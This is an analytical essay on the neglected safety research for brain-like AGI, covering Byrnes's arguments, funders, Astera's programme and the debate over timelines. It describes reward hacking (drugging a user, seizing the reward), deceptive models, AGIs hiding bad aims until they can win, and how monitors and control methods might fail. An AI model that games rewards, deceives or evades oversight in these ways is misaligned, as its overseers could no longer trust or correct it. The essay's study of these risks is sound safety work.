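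Carauleanu, Vaiana and colleagues (2024), in *Towards Safe and Honest AI Agents with Neural Self-Other Overlap*, tested self-other overlap training on three LLMs with 7, 27 and 78 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model). The smallest, from the French company Mistral, gave deceptive answers 73.6 per cent of the time before the training and 17.2 per cent afterwards, with no observed loss of general ability. Deception also fell in the two larger models. The workshop version of the paper reports a fall from 95.2 to 15.9 per cent for the Mistral model, and less deception among simple reinforcement learning agents too. The starting rates differ by more than 20 percentage points, so the exact numbers probably depend a lot on the set-up, but the drop is large in both versions.

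It is less clear what the model has learned. A kind person might well lie to a burglar, so an honest answer in this test isn't evidence of compassion. The technique also differs from the circuit Byrnes has in mind, which would produce compassion when a friend has a feeling and spite when an enemy has the same feeling. Self-other overlap borrows one general idea about empathy without addressing how the brain produces it, which is also why testing it takes few resources.

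It would easily have met Open Philanthropy's condition about LLMs. It might also have fitted one of the starred areas, alternatives to adversarial training, where the funder wanted ways to improve a model's worst behaviour, ideally without searching for every input that triggers it. However, a model that still deceives people one time in six would be far from meeting that aim.

The Foresight Institute, a non-profit that supports research on emerging technologies, and AE Studio itself funded these experiments, according to *Reducing LLM deception at scale with self-other overlap fine-tuning* (Carauleanu, de Lucena and colleagues, 2025), a summary of the results. Zarncke, whom the 2025 survey lists under AE Studio, co-wrote that summary. Like Herd, he started with work on brains and later did at least some of his work on LLMs.

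Foresight Institute also asks for neuroscience directly. Its *Neurotechnology for Safe AI Grant* supports projects that turn findings about the brain into tools for alignment, which it hopes will keep AI from developing "alien reasoning". A proposal to study social instincts would need much less justification here than in either of the large calls. But Foresight would rather fund practical tools that can spread quickly than costly long-term research. It is especially interested in "lo-fi" emulations, which imitate how a brain behaves without copying all of its structure. Its past grants include one for simulating how a brain grows from a single cell and another for AI modelled on small, repeated brain circuits. Byrnes wants researchers to study the innate drives that steer the brain's learning, but an emulation could reproduce much human behaviour without anyone finding out how those drives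 work.

Patrick Mineault and colleagues made a broader case for this kind of work in *NeuroAI for AI Safety*, a 2024 roadmap backed by the Amaranth Foundation, which funds neuroscience. They point out that humans are the only known example of general intelligence, and that people cope with unfamiliar situations and cooperate fairly well. Their suggestions include training AI on recordings of brain activity, using neuroscientists' methods to study the insides of artificial networks, and working out the brain's loss functions, the quantities it learns to minimise. The last of these is close to Byrnes's question about where human rewards come from. A funder who finds Byrnes's work too speculative could use the roadmap to support related research, much of which would be useful even if AGI turns out to be an LLM.

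### Rejected, not requested or never submitted

The public record doesn't show whether the large funders turned down any proposals on brain-like AGI safety. Neither Open Philanthropy nor UK AISI has named the unsuccessful applicants on its pages about the calls. More than 700 proposals to the Alignment Project failed, and some of them may have been about the brain.

There is much stronger evidence that Open Philanthropy didn't ask for research on brain-like AGI safety than that UK AISI didn't. Open Philanthropy listed 21 areas without mentioning the subject, said it would give priority to those areas, and wanted every project to have some bearing on LLMs. UK AISI invited any proposal that answered its two broad questions. It didn't list social instincts as a problem, but a researcher who wanted to study them had good reason to apply.

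Perhaps nobody applied. Byrnes already had a salary and advised against reshaping research to please a funder, Herd had moved to work on LLMs, and few other people could have written a strong proposal. This explanation is a guess about motives, and neither funder has reported a lack of applications.

A lack of applications could still have affected later funding. Open Philanthropy described its call as partly an experiment to measure demand for safety funding, and urged people to send in an idea even if they weren't sure they would accept a grant. Anyone who didn't apply because of the condition about LLMs would have made demand for other research look smaller than it was.

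In February 2026, UK AISI said its next round would open that summer. But by August, it said in *The Alignment Project* that applications were closed and a similar programme was unlikely in 2026. The institute expected to run more grant programmes for academics instead, which would suit a university neuroscientist better than an independent researcher like Byrnes.

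## Astera's billion-dollar programme to build brain-inspired AGI

On 25 February 2026, Jed McCaleb committed Astera, which sponsors Byrnes, to spending over $1 billion in the coming decade on brain-inspired AGI, the kind Byrnes worries about. British ministers had announced the first grants from the £27 million Alignment Project five days earlier. In *Dileep George joins Astera to lead its neuro-inspired AGI effort* (2026), McCaleb put George in charge of the programme. Byrnes had publicly urged George in 2024 to solve the safety problem first.

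### From Obelisk to a billion dollars

McCaleb and the biologist Seemay Chou founded Astera in 2020, and its AGI team, Obelisk, started the same year. Astera had therefore been trying to build brain-inspired AGI for about two years when it hired Byrnes. According to Astera's *AGI Program*, an older description of the project, Obelisk didn't have to raise money, make a profit or publish anything. The team tested its ideas on reinforcement learning tasks where people still did much better than the best AI.

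Astera rapidly expanded the project in December 2025, when it made the neuroscientist Doris Tsao chief scientist of a new neuroscience programme and promised the programme more than $600 million over ten years (Astera, 2025). Tsao is known for working out how primate brains represent faces. She suspects the brain builds its whole picture of the world from basic units and rules for combining them, much as people build sentences from words and grammar. Her team plans to record from large numbers of neurons, work out the rules, and then write new patterns into the brain to see whether they produce the predicted perceptions.

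George joined two months later from Google DeepMind. He had previously co-founded two brain-inspired companies, Numenta and Vicarious. Vicarious became known for breaking CAPTCHAs, the distorted-text puzzles that websites use to keep out bots. He told Forbes that he preferred a philanthropist's money because startups have to worry about the next demo and the next fundraising round. According to the interview, which QOSHE republished as *This Crypto Billionaire Wants To Use The Human Brain As A Blueprint* (2026), he aims to have 30 researchers by the end of the year, and the $600 million for neuroscience is in addition to the $1 billion for AGI. Together they are nearly two thirds of the $2.5 billion endowment that Built In SF's *Astera* reports.

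### What the team is studying

McCaleb and George both doubt that bigger transformers, the neural networks behind LLMs, will lead to AGI. McCaleb argues that these systems need enormous amounts of data where a person needs a few examples, and that they don't keep learning from experience as people do. He doesn't expect them to stop improving, but he complains that nearly all the commercial money goes into one approach.

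Miguel Lázaro-Gredilla, who came with George from Google DeepMind, leads the research on world-models with "hierarchical latent variables". A latent variable is something a model infers without observing it directly. For example, a robot sees a hand, a bowl and a carton, and infers that someone is pouring milk. At a higher level, it infers that they are making breakfast. A planner that can plan at the level of making breakfast doesn't have to work out every hand movement in advance, so it can plan much further ahead.

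By July 2026, Astera's *Neuro-AI* listed six example research questions, up from Obelisk's three, but no results. The team wants to know how an agent adapts to a changing world, plans, reasons about things that didn't happen, and works out which of its actions earned a reward. In the shop example, these questions are about how the agent learns and uses V, and none is about what r should be. That fits Byrnes's complaint that neuroscientists who work on AI neglect that question. McCaleb does know that somebody will have to supply motivation, since he told Forbes that it is one of the things missing from transformers.

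### Safety and openness at Astera

McCaleb thinks brain-inspired AI could be safer because people would have a better chance of understanding it. He told Forbes that an LLM is an abstract mathematical thing that ends up being very alien. His view is plausible for some purposes, since neuroscientists could use the same tools to study a brain-like AI and a human brain. But people understand each other largely because they share the same innate drives. An AGI with something like a human cortex but a reward function unrelated to those drives would think in familiar ways about goals that no human has had.

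In *AI Safety*, Astera promises to keep assessing potential harms and to evaluate the implications before releasing code or publishing results. Obelisk had made much the same promise. Astera also argues that discovering that one brain-like design is much safer or more dangerous than another would be valuable, because it could influence what others build. Its largest safety effort is Simplex, a group that studies how artificial and biological neural networks organise information internally. Simplex hopes to develop tools for monitoring and steering AI, including today's most advanced models. Simplex's budget doesn't seem to be public. Its subject is different from Byrnes's, since people with a tool for reading an AGI's goals would still have to work out which goals to give it.

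Astera's promise of caution is hard to reconcile with its commitment to openness. It says it will share its results, data, code and methods as they come, because it considers the work too important to keep secret, and it says elsewhere that everything it funds is released openly. Openness would help outsiders check the neuroscience, but it could also give anyone who wanted to build an AGI the part Byrnes would least want them to have. Astera's safety statement doesn't set a threshold for withholding a result or name anyone who would decide.

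It is unclear whether George's team has its own safety staff. Astera's *Leadership* listed no head of safety in September 2026, but it covers only the people in charge. Byrnes has no listed role in the programme. In November, Astera still listed him as one of its three independent fellows, who are supported by a separate division. It did not list Herd, although it has also funded his work.

Astera's description of its AI research has also changed. In April 2026, Astera's *Neuro-AI* began with the obstacles to "safe and successful AGI". By July that phrase was gone, and a new introduction discussed efficiency and the brain's low power consumption. Astera has a separate statement on safety, so the change may be only editorial.

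### Byrnes's argument with George

In 2024 George explained on a podcast why he was fairly relaxed about AGI. He expected it to develop gradually, so that people would notice problems as they arose and adapt. He wanted AI to remain a tool for humanity and saw no reason to build it in a way that made people obsolete. This view has much merit, since engineers made cars and aeroplanes safer by studying how they failed, and it is difficult to fix a machine before anyone knows its design.

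Byrnes answered in July 2024 with a long post addressed to George. Both expected LLMs to fall short of AGI, thought a single learning algorithm in the cortex might be the key to it, and were not keen on government regulation of large training runs. George had compared the LLM companies to the makers of airships, and people like himself to the Wright brothers. He therefore set out to learn how the cortex learns, but Byrnes wanted someone to work out how to give an AGI based on the cortex good motives before anyone succeeded in that. He thought George would be excellent at this work.

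Byrnes couldn't recall George ever discussing an AGI's motives, so he responded to three positions George might take. George might want to leave motives out, but Byrnes argued that an AGI without any would never learn much, just as people get good at maths partly because they want to think about it. George might instead choose a motive that sounds harmless, such as curiosity. Byrnes replied that a curious AGI would have a reason to take control of its own situation if it expected people to run out of interesting things for it to do. Finally, George might hope that the answer would become obvious once researchers understood the cortex. Byrnes thought it wouldn't, because innate drives come mainly from the hypothalamus and brainstem.

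He was also pessimistic about adapting as problems arose. His examples were pandemics and climate change, which people have known about for a long time without solving. He admitted that he had cherry-picked them, and they prove only that noticing a problem isn't always enough. His better argument is that an AGI with bad aims might not cause small problems first. People who plan a coup usually behave themselves until they think they can win, and a capable AGI could do the same.

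On keeping AI as a tool, Byrnes asked whether George expected AGIs to eventually found and run most companies. He imagined an owner with millions of AGIs, each running part of a business empire. An owner who checked their decisions would slow them down and lose to a competitor who didn't. The AGIs might still be tools in a legal sense, but the owner would have almost no idea what they were doing. A law against AGI-run companies wouldn't help much if a human could sign the paperwork.

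George's approach seems right for failures that an AI has no reason to hide, which include nearly everything that goes wrong with AI in a laboratory. It is much weaker against deception, and Byrnes suspects people would have little time to react anyway.

 

Byrnes probably goes too far, though, when he claims that research on the cortex will do almost nothing for alignment. His own plan for giving an AGI particular desires depends on finding and adjusting concepts inside it, and Tsao's experiments could help with that. The comments under Byrnes's post soon turned to whether LLMs would reach AGI, and George didn't join in.

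### "The Era of Experience"

Byrnes had a similar argument the following year with David Silver and Richard Sutton, two of the best-known researchers in reinforcement learning. In *Welcome to the Era of Experience* (2025), Silver and Sutton predict that AI will soon learn mostly from its own experience because human data is running out. Their example is AlphaProof, a program that started with about 100,000 formal mathematical proofs written by humans and then generated 100 million more. They want agents that learn continuously for years, act in the real world and pursue long-term goals.

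Silver and Sutton would base such agents' rewards on measurable results, such as exam marks, profits or carbon dioxide levels. They don't want people to judge each action in advance, because an agent can't then discover a strategy that its judges fail to appreciate. For a user who wants to get fitter, a neural network would select signals such as heart rate, sleep and steps and combine them into one reward. The agent would learn to maximise that reward, while the system adjusted the combination according to how satisfied the user said they were.

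Silver and Sutton acknowledge that these agents would give people fewer chances to intervene and might be harder to interpret. But they see three safety benefits. An agent that keeps learning could notice that it was upsetting people and change its behaviour. People could correct a bad reward function by trial and error, for example before an agent told to make paperclips used up the Earth's resources. And experiments in the physical world take time, which might slow an AI's self-improvement. They don't promise perfect alignment, and they call for more research.

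Byrnes (2025), in *“The Era of Experience” has an unsolved technical alignment problem*, agrees that powerful AI will probably learn this way but thinks the safety proposal would fail. The agent could raise the step count by strapping the user's fitness tracker to a paint shaker, and the hours of sleep by drugging the user. Some invented numbers show why adjusting the combination doesn't solve this. Let the reward be

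r = a × (thousands of steps) + b × (hours of sleep)

where the system can choose any positive a and b. An honest day with 8,000 steps and 7 hours of sleep earns 8a + 7b. A day with the paint shaker and the drugs might record 30,000 steps and 10 hours, and earn 30a + 10b. The second day wins by 22a + 3b, whatever the weights. A neural network could use a more complicated rule, such as ignoring steps above 12,000, but the agent could then just run the shaker until it reached 12,000.

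Silver and Sutton could reply that a drugged user would complain and that the complaint would change the reward. Byrnes answers that an agent rewarded for satisfaction has a reason to force people to report it. The disagreement is about whether people can correct the agent before it is able to stop them. Trial and error works if they can, but Silver and Sutton give no reason to expect that they always can.

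Even a perfect reward function might not be enough to control an AGI. An agent chooses between plans using V, its own estimate of future reward, and finds out the true reward, r, only after acting. In an unfamiliar situation V and r can differ, which researchers call goal misgeneralisation. Byrnes's example is a person whose learned values lead them to refuse an addictive drug, even though their brain's reward function would reward taking it. Some people with an addiction even take medicine that blocks the pleasure, which amounts to editing their own reward function. This is admirable in a person, but an AGI that did the same would alarm a programmer who was relying on the reward function.

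Byrnes also doesn't expect an agent to become kind by watching people. If it sees a man named Ahmed queue for ice cream, it learns that queuing is a way to get ice cream, and perhaps what Ahmed wants, but it doesn't learn to care about Ahmed or about queuing fairly. Most people also pick up some of the norm of queuing fairly because they have an innate wish to fit in.

One reader objected that an AI that games its rewards will write papers that look good but are wrong, so companies may have to solve much of this problem before AI can become very capable. The reader noted that AlphaZero reached superhuman strength at games where cheating was practically impossible. Byrnes replied that a company could reward its AI after checking that the money was in the bank. This method would make the AI profitable and would keep working until the AI could seize control of the reward. The objection still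 gives some reason for hope, because money in the bank is much easier to check than most of what people want from an AI.

Sutton answered Byrnes on X, and his other statements suggest how much the two disagree. According to Rifat's *What is the future of AI alignment?*, Sutton argued in 2023 that it might one day be desirable or even necessary to grant advanced AI agents autonomy. Shanghai Municipal Government's *AI fear exaggerated* (2025) quotes him blaming fear of AI on organisations and people who benefit from it. He has also asked why anyone worries about AIs that don't exist yet. Byrnes pointed out that Sutton's own chapter makes detailed predictions about such AIs by reasoning about their algorithms, and that people can reason about their motives the same way.

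Silver has said that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority, and on a podcast he said he didn't have the answers. This frustrated Byrnes more than it reassured him. He thought Silver was capable of much better ideas and hadn't tried very hard to find them.

### More money for alternatives to LLMs

A year after the chapter came out, Silver had a company, Ineffable Intelligence, to put the chapter's ideas into practice. According to Cooley's *Ineffable Intelligence Announces $1.1 Billion Seed Financing* (2026), the company intends to build a "superlearner" that discovers all knowledge from its own experience. Fortune (2026) calls its seed round the largest ever in Europe. Sovereign AI, a British government fund, has also invested. The government that runs the Alignment Project therefore owns part of a company whose founder published a safety proposal with the problems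 Byrnes describes.

Yann LeCun, formerly Meta's chief AI scientist, raised $1 billion for AMI, which builds world-models. Byrnes had criticised LeCun's earlier plan for aligning such a system for much the same reasons he criticised Silver and Sutton's plan. According to Tech Times' *Jeff Bezos Bets On Flourish* (2026), Flourish, a startup backed by Jeff Bezos, studies real neurons in the hope of building AI that uses about as much power as a laptop. The company may be more interested in low-power computing than in agents.

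| Builder | Approach | Money announced | Safety plan |
|---|---|---|---|
| Astera | AGI inspired by the brain | Over $1 billion across ten years | Weigh harms before release; fund Simplex |
| Ineffable | Learning from experience | $1.1 billion | Company plan unclear; Silver's 2025 proposal |
| AMI | World-models | $1 billion | Company plan unclear; LeCun's earlier proposal |
| Flourish | Copying principles from neurons | $500 million | Unclear |

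The three companies raised $2.6 billion between them. LLM companies spend far more, but several well-funded teams are now looking for the kind of algorithm Byrnes expects to lead to AGI.

Spending on safety is far lower. Astera's commitment works out at about $100 million a year, and an Astera job advertisement gave a similar range of $50 million to $100 million for Obelisk. Byrnes's salary isn't public, but if one researcher costs $200,000 a year, including overheads, one or two would cost $200,000 to $400,000. Astera would then be spending 250 to 500 times as much on building brain-inspired AGI as on Byrnes's kind of safety research, or 125 to 250 times as much at the bottom of the advertised range.

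These ratios leave out Simplex. They also exaggerate the gap in effort, because builders need computers while Byrnes mostly needs time to read. Headcount is a fairer comparison. If George reaches his target of 30 researchers, he will have 15 to 30 for every person working on what goals a brain-like AGI should have.

### A builder that pays for safety research

One could see Byrnes's position at Astera as lucky, because his sponsor has now hired some of the people most likely to need the reward function he is looking for. Astera also isn't under the commercial pressure that worries him in companies. McCaleb could easily ask George to read Byrnes's work, and George already knows at least one person who would be glad to collaborate.

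But there is no public evidence that George's team uses Byrnes's research. The freedom that suits Byrnes also means that nobody has to act on his findings. A team building AGI that wanted to use his work directly would probably list reward function design among its research questions.

Another possible worry is that Byrnes depends on McCaleb, who has an interest in his conclusions. If Byrnes showed that alignment for brain-like AGI has no solution, as he thought he might, that would be awkward for McCaleb, who had just promised $1 billion to build such an AGI. McCaleb has less to lose than an investor, since he isn't trying to make a profit, but he has staked much of his fortune and reputation on the idea that the brain offers a safer route to AGI.

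So far, Byrnes's published work gives little support to this worry, and the conflict isn't new, because Obelisk was at Astera before he was. The conflict would matter more if he found something that Astera shouldn't publish or build, since McCaleb runs the AGI programme and also funds the research that might give him reason to stop it. Another funder could remove most of Byrnes's dependence on McCaleb by paying his salary.

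## What the small number of researchers would mean if brain-like AGI is built

Astera and its rivals may need decades to build brain-like AGI, or may never manage it. If they take decades, one safety researcher today could be enough to keep the subject going until others join. Byrnes expects much less notice, for reasons he gives in *Foom & Doom 1* and *Foom & Doom 2*, a pair of essays from June 2025. "Foom" is old slang among AI safety researchers for a sudden leap in AI ability, and "doom" refers to the catastrophe many of them think would follow.

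Byrnes expects an obscure algorithm to become a superintelligence within about two years of first looking impressive. By superintelligence he means AI that figures things out much better and faster than people in essentially every field. He guesses that more than 95 per cent of people in AI alignment, safety and governance instead think LLMs are on a smooth path to superintelligence. As a rough check, he scrolled past 20 posts on the Alignment Forum before he found one that neither concerned LLMs nor assumed that they would keep scaling. If that guess is right, fewer than 55 of the 1,100 people in the 2025 headcount disagree with the majority. One reader replied that everyone had been talking about LLMs so intensely that they had stopped thinking about other kinds of AGI.

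### Will LLMs reach AGI?

Byrnes thinks LLMs will never reach AGI, whatever data, training or extra software their developers add. *Foom & Doom 1* doesn't defend this claim, and he expected events to settle it quite soon. He gives most of his reasons in the second essay. Scientists come up with ideas, discard the bad ones and build on the rest for generations. An LLM can do some of this within a session, but the model doesn't change permanently as a person's mind does. He also points out that children who grow up without a grammatical language will create one, as happened with Nicaraguan Sign Language. He doesn't think an LLM trained without any grammatical language would do the same.

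The evidence since then is mostly against him. METR, an organisation that tests AI capabilities, measures the length of task that a model can complete half the time, based on how long the task would take a skilled person. That length was about an hour in March 2025. In *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly and are getting harder to measure* (November 2026), METR reported lengths of up to 27 hours on a new set of harder tasks and found that the length was doubling about every 3.6 months.

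Byrnes's test for AGI, building a company with a billion dollars in annual revenue, would take people years. If it takes one person five years, or 10,000 working hours, that is about 8.5 doublings from 27 hours, and the trend would get there in the middle of 2029. But most of METR's tasks involve software, and the 27-hour figure comes from tasks with checkable answers, while running a company is much messier.

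The AI Futures Project, which wrote the *AI 2027* scenario, expects faster progress. In *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (November 2026), its forecasters say that AI able to replace the best human AI researchers will probably arrive in 2027 unless people deliberately slow down. They give a 35 to 65 per cent chance that AI will outperform top experts at virtually everything before 2028. They rely mainly on an estimate of how much AI already speeds up research at one company, which is much less direct evidence than METR's tests.

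The best recent evidence for Byrnes's view comes from Epoch AI's *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (October 2026). The researchers asked two models to invent a training method as good as a recent human one that the models hadn't seen, which is close to the ability Byrnes thinks LLMs lack. After thousands of dollars' worth of experiments, GPT-5.6 Sol achieved 15 per cent of the human method's gain and Claude Fable 5 achieved 2 per cent. Two newer models did better, but they already knew about the method. LLMs are improving quickly, however, so a failure in October is weak evidence about what they will never be able to do.

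To explain the progress, Byrnes argues in *LLMs are still mostly powered by imitative learning not RL* (2026) that reinforcement learning mainly improves how LLMs use what they have already learned from human text. In the comments he imagines a problem that takes 20 correct steps in a row. A model that gets each step right 10 per cent of the time will solve it once in 10²⁰ attempts, which in practice means never. If training raises that to 95 per cent, the model will solve the problem 36 per cent of the time, though it already knew every step. This is a good reason not to treat a new ability as evidence of a new kind of intelligence, and it also suggests that LLMs could become much more capable without one.

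He makes a similar point about mathematics. AlphaZero, a DeepMind program, surpassed centuries of human knowledge of chess and go in training runs of up to 72 hours, while an LLM learns the mathematics people have already developed and adds a little to it. His examples predate November 2026, when researchers used AI to prove the Riemann hypothesis, which is harder to describe as a small addition.

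Byrnes hasn't changed his mind. He wrote in the same comments that LLMs can't figure things out as humans can, "not now and not ever", but admitted that he found it tricky to turn this into concrete predictions. He was confident that LLMs could not wipe out humanity and also invent technology centuries ahead of ours and colonise the galaxy, but he only leaned towards thinking that they could not wipe out humanity at all. On 4 December 2026, after the November results had come out, he published a new edition of *My AGI safety research*. He said that his main worry had not changed since 2019, and copied his description of it from the previous year with minor updates.

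A funder can't do much with a prediction that might be proved wrong only when it is too late to act. Byrnes's diplomatic argument for spreading research across several kinds of AI doesn't depend on that prediction.

### Is there a better algorithm to find?

Byrnes's main evidence that a better algorithm exists is the human cortex. It contains about 100 million repeating units, each with roughly six layers, and he thinks they all run more or less the same learning algorithm. The design for the whole brain has to fit in the small human genome, yet that one design was enough for people to invent farming, computers and rockets. He concludes that nobody would need to adapt an AGI to each new job. A person can learn to operate an unfamiliar remote-controlled robot within hours, and he expects an AGI to do the same.

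Byrnes responds to the objection that, if such a valuable algorithm existed, one might expect somebody to have found it by now. He associates it with Paul Christiano, an alignment researcher who has long argued for gradual progress. Byrnes concedes that profitable technologies seldom appear out of nowhere, but gives wheels on suitcases as an example of one that did. Researchers were also confused about cause and effect in statistics for decades until Judea Pearl and others worked out a simple framework.

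In 2025 Byrnes also cited the Riemann hypothesis, which had resisted mathematicians despite a million-dollar prize. The proof fits his point that a problem can look hopeless until somebody solves it. But it strengthens another objection, that LLMs will discover the new algorithm themselves. Byrnes doubted this, and added that he wasn't sure he cared, because he worries about what happens after the discovery, whoever makes it.

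A different critic suggested that researchers may have found the algorithm already, quoting the neuroscientist Beren Millidge's claim that machine learning has "basically cracked many of the secrets of the cortex". The critic also pointed out that several alternatives to the transformer perform about as well as it does, but not much better, which may mean that size matters more than design. Byrnes's essay contains a partial answer, which is that anyone who really understood the cortex could simulate it and get something that invents scientific theories, whereas the existing simulations are toys. This argument works well against neuroscientists who claim to understand the cortex, but less well against someone who thinks LLMs arrived at similar principles by another route, since LLMs are no longer toys.

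Byrnes guesses that brain-like superintelligence will arrive in 5 to 25 years, and doesn't give a narrower range. One commenter, who considered a new approach possible but far from certain, gave about a 20 per cent chance of AGI in the next decade if progress on LLMs stalled.

### How small a team, and how cheap a computer?

Byrnes thinks that one gaming graphics chip might be enough to run a human-level AGI at human speed, and even to train it from scratch. He expects training to take about a thousandth of the computation used for the leading LLMs of 2022. GPT-4 took about 2 × 10²⁵ arithmetic operations, so a thousandth would be 2 × 10²². A commenter put the price of 3 × 10²³ operations at about $200,000 in 2025. At that rate, a training run would cost around $13,000. In practice, Byrnes expects researchers to use about ten data-centre chips and finish in a couple of weeks.

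If Byrnes is right, tens of thousands of groups around the world could train a superintelligence once they knew how. Governments that monitor large data centres would miss nearly all of them. This matters to funders because much of AI governance assumes that advanced AI will come from a handful of companies with large data centres. Byrnes also worries that campaigns against LLMs will help the researchers trying to replace LLMs, who can present themselves as the campaigners' allies. He thinks most of these researchers sincerely but wrongly believe that their systems would be easier to control or understand.

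His hardware figure is based on his own opinions about what the brain computes, and other people's estimates are very different. One reader, who thought the bottleneck was moving data, suggested 5,000 graphics chips, using an OpenAI model's numbers, which the reader hadn't fully checked. At an assumed $30,000 each, those chips would cost $150 million, which Ineffable and AMI could afford but hobbyists couldn't.

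Ryan Greenblatt, an AI safety researcher, has a more important objection. He expects the first version of any new algorithm to be inefficient. He thinks that more than a year before anyone could train a superintelligence on a gaming chip, somebody would use a huge cluster, in data centres already built for LLMs, to train a cruder system that could automate much of AI research. This seems likely, because engineers usually get something to work before they make it efficient. Large companies and governments would then have a better chance of noticing the new algorithm.

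### How much warning?

Byrnes estimates that it would take between 0 and 30 person-years of research to get from the first impressive brain-like system to superintelligence. By his reading, the *AI 2027* scenario involves millions of person-years of work for the same transition. George's planned team at Astera could do 30 person-years of work in a year. Byrnes expects the transition to take at most two years, and he doesn't rule out that a single training run could complete it in a week.

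Byrnes's reason is that a brain-like system can't learn its abilities by imitating human text. An LLM becomes useful early because it imitates people, but he thinks it then struggles to get far beyond them. A brain-like system has to work things out from scratch, as AlphaZero did, so it will look useless until it can do something that LLMs can't. By then its developers will have done most of the work, and they could make it more capable by giving it more neurons, running it faster or copying it. Unlike older versions of the argument, his doesn't require the system to redesign itself.

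He also expects no products along the way, because a cheap system doesn't need revenue to pay for its computers and engineers would rather improve it than sell a version that will soon be out of date. Funders who are waiting for brain-like AI products as a signal to act may therefore never see any.

Greenblatt disagrees with most of this. He thinks developers would combine early brain-like systems with LLMs or also train them on human text, and that either approach would make the systems useful sooner and progress more gradual. He also notes that computers took many years to pass through the human range at chess and go. He estimates from AlphaZero's results that going from a skilled go player to a strongly superhuman one takes 30 to 300 times as much computing power.

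In general, Greenblatt expects slower progress than AlphaZero made. He measures ability in standard deviations, a measure of how widely people differ, and estimates that going from skilled to strongly superhuman takes 5.5 standard deviations. When AI systems are matching the best humans, he expects ten times the computing power to add only about 1.2 standard deviations. At that rate, the full 5.5 would take 10^(5.5/1.2), or nearly 40,000, times as much computing power.

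Another commenter argued that evolution can only keep changes that help right away, so if the brain's algorithm consists of 20 inventions, each should have been useful without the later ones. Researchers who had found half the inventions might have a mediocre AGI and years of work ahead. A third reader replied with the example of a steam engine. People developed it gradually from cruder machines, but somebody who copies a modern one part by part may have nothing that works until the last part is in place.

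Byrnes accepts that brain-like AI will work badly before it works well, but he thinks nobody will care about the bad versions because they will be worse than LLMs. He also doubts that imitation would help. He argues that if a device in Alice's head made her repeat whatever Bob said, she would learn less, because she could no longer say "huh?" when Bob made no sense. Greenblatt answered that he had something less crude in mind, and that developers only need to get some benefit from human data. Byrnes later looked into how LLMs had become more efficient and decided in 2026 that he stood by his essay, because he thinks many of the gains came from features of LLMs that a brain-like system wouldn't share.

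Greenblatt's argument is probably stronger than Byrnes's. Progress would be as abrupt as Byrnes expects only if developers found almost no use for a half-finished algorithm, even when they could combine it with very good LLMs. But even a transition of four or five years would leave little time for safety research at the pace Byrnes has managed so far.

### Which safety methods would carry over?

The programme's small size would matter more if developers couldn't reuse what hundreds of other researchers have learned about LLMs, and Byrnes thinks they mostly couldn't. In *Foom & Doom 2*, he compares why an LLM and a brain-like AGI would each produce a particular output as part of a skilful plan. He says 99 per cent of the explanation for the LLM is that a person might have written the same thing in that situation, whereas 99 per cent of the explanation for the AGI is that the output serves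 a plan its past and present rewards have made it want to carry out.

He illustrates the first figure with a hard mathematical proof and some invented probabilities. An untrained network might produce the proof with probability 10⁻⁵⁰. Learning to predict human text raises this to 0.1 per cent, training on people's ratings to 1 per cent, and reinforcement learning on checkable problems to 30 per cent. Text prediction therefore makes success 10⁴⁷ times as likely, and the last two stages together make it another 300 times as likely. Kind behaviour in human writing is usually not a cover for treachery, and he thinks LLMs inherit this pattern along with their abilities, but a brain-like AGI wouldn't.

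His objections to particular methods follow from this difference or from the fact that a brain-like AGI would keep learning. The last column is a guess at what would survive these objections.

| Method for LLMs | Byrnes's objection | What might still be useful |
|---|---|---|
| Training on people's ratings | Ratings nudge behaviour that an LLM already has; here the reward would have to create all of it | Ratings as one of several signals |
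| Interpretability | The AGI would have millions of concepts, and they would keep changing | Tools for finding the concepts that a planted desire refers to |
| Weaker AIs that check stronger ones | A checker can't judge a decision that depends on months of learning on the job | Checks on short, separate tasks |
| Tests of dangerous abilities | The AGI could fail a test and work out the answer later | Tests early in training, in a secure sandbox |

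If developers train an LLM too hard to score well on a model of human ratings, it produces meaningless outputs that score highly, such as the word "bean" over and over. These outputs are annoying but harmless. Byrnes expects a powerful reinforcement learner to search just as hard for high scores, but to find a competent plan that its developers never wanted. Developers can prevent this problem in an LLM by limiting how far the ratings change it, but the same limit would stop a brain-like AGI from learning much at all.

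Greenblatt replied under the essay that training on ratings, interpretability and AI control could all transfer straightforwardly. He regards both LLMs and programs like MuZero as machine learning, and thinks developers could move gradually from one to the other. Byrnes agrees that both are machine learning but is baffled that anyone would find this reassuring. Byrnes seems right about the ratings, because they do such a different job in the two systems. He is less convincing about interpretability, because in *New version of "Intro to Brain-Like-AGI Safety"* he argues only that people shouldn't rely on it alone, and he would be happy to see it as part of a plan.

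Research on the safety of brain-like AGI could also help with LLMs. Byrnes thinks that the more developers train LLMs by reinforcement, the more they dilute the decency that LLMs get from human text. A commenter on his 2026 post thought that this could happen quickly even if reinforcement learning contributes very little information, because an LLM's goals might take up far less information than its knowledge of facts, such as which pastries every bakery sells. Byrnes called that a very reasonable position. If LLMs reach AGI, he expects developers to get them there with more reinforcement learning and with learning that never stops. Safety researchers would then face many of the problems he has been writing about.

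### LLMs that become more like brains

Herd's work centers on that possibility, specifically LLMs with a lasting memory and more control over their own plans. In 2023 he expected programs that gave an LLM a memory and a planner to become useful soon. They didn't, and he admits that his early forecasts were wrong about speed. Coding agents now keep notes and lists of goals, so the direction he predicted looks about right.

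Herd is more hopeful than Byrnes about the methods such a system would allow. For example, a separate copy of the model could review an agent's plan before the agent acts. Developers can already do something like this, and they have commercial reasons to, since agents that make expensive mistakes are hard to sell. Herd still worries that an agent's goals could drift as it learns, and he thinks much of Byrnes's analysis applies to LLMs once they are trained with more reinforcement learning and direct their own learning.

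Byrnes doubts that developers can get there from LLMs, and titled one of his essays *You can't imitation-learn how to continual-learn*. A commenter objected that he had defined continual learning too narrowly, and that any system that can acquire new knowledge and skills is learning continually. They cited February 2026 work by Sakana, a Japanese AI company, on updating an LLM instantly from a document. Learning from a document is still some way from building a new science over decades, but a developer may not need that much to create the problem Herd describes.

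Herd's position is attractive to a funder because it doesn't require a bet on one kind of AI. Research on reward functions, or on how an agent's goals change as it learns, could be useful for both LLMs and brain-like AGI. The position gives a funder less reason to support the neuroscience, because a developer who adds memory to an LLM has no obvious use for a map of the hypothalamus unless training on rewards has already eroded the model's decent behavior.

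### Reasons to leave the programme small

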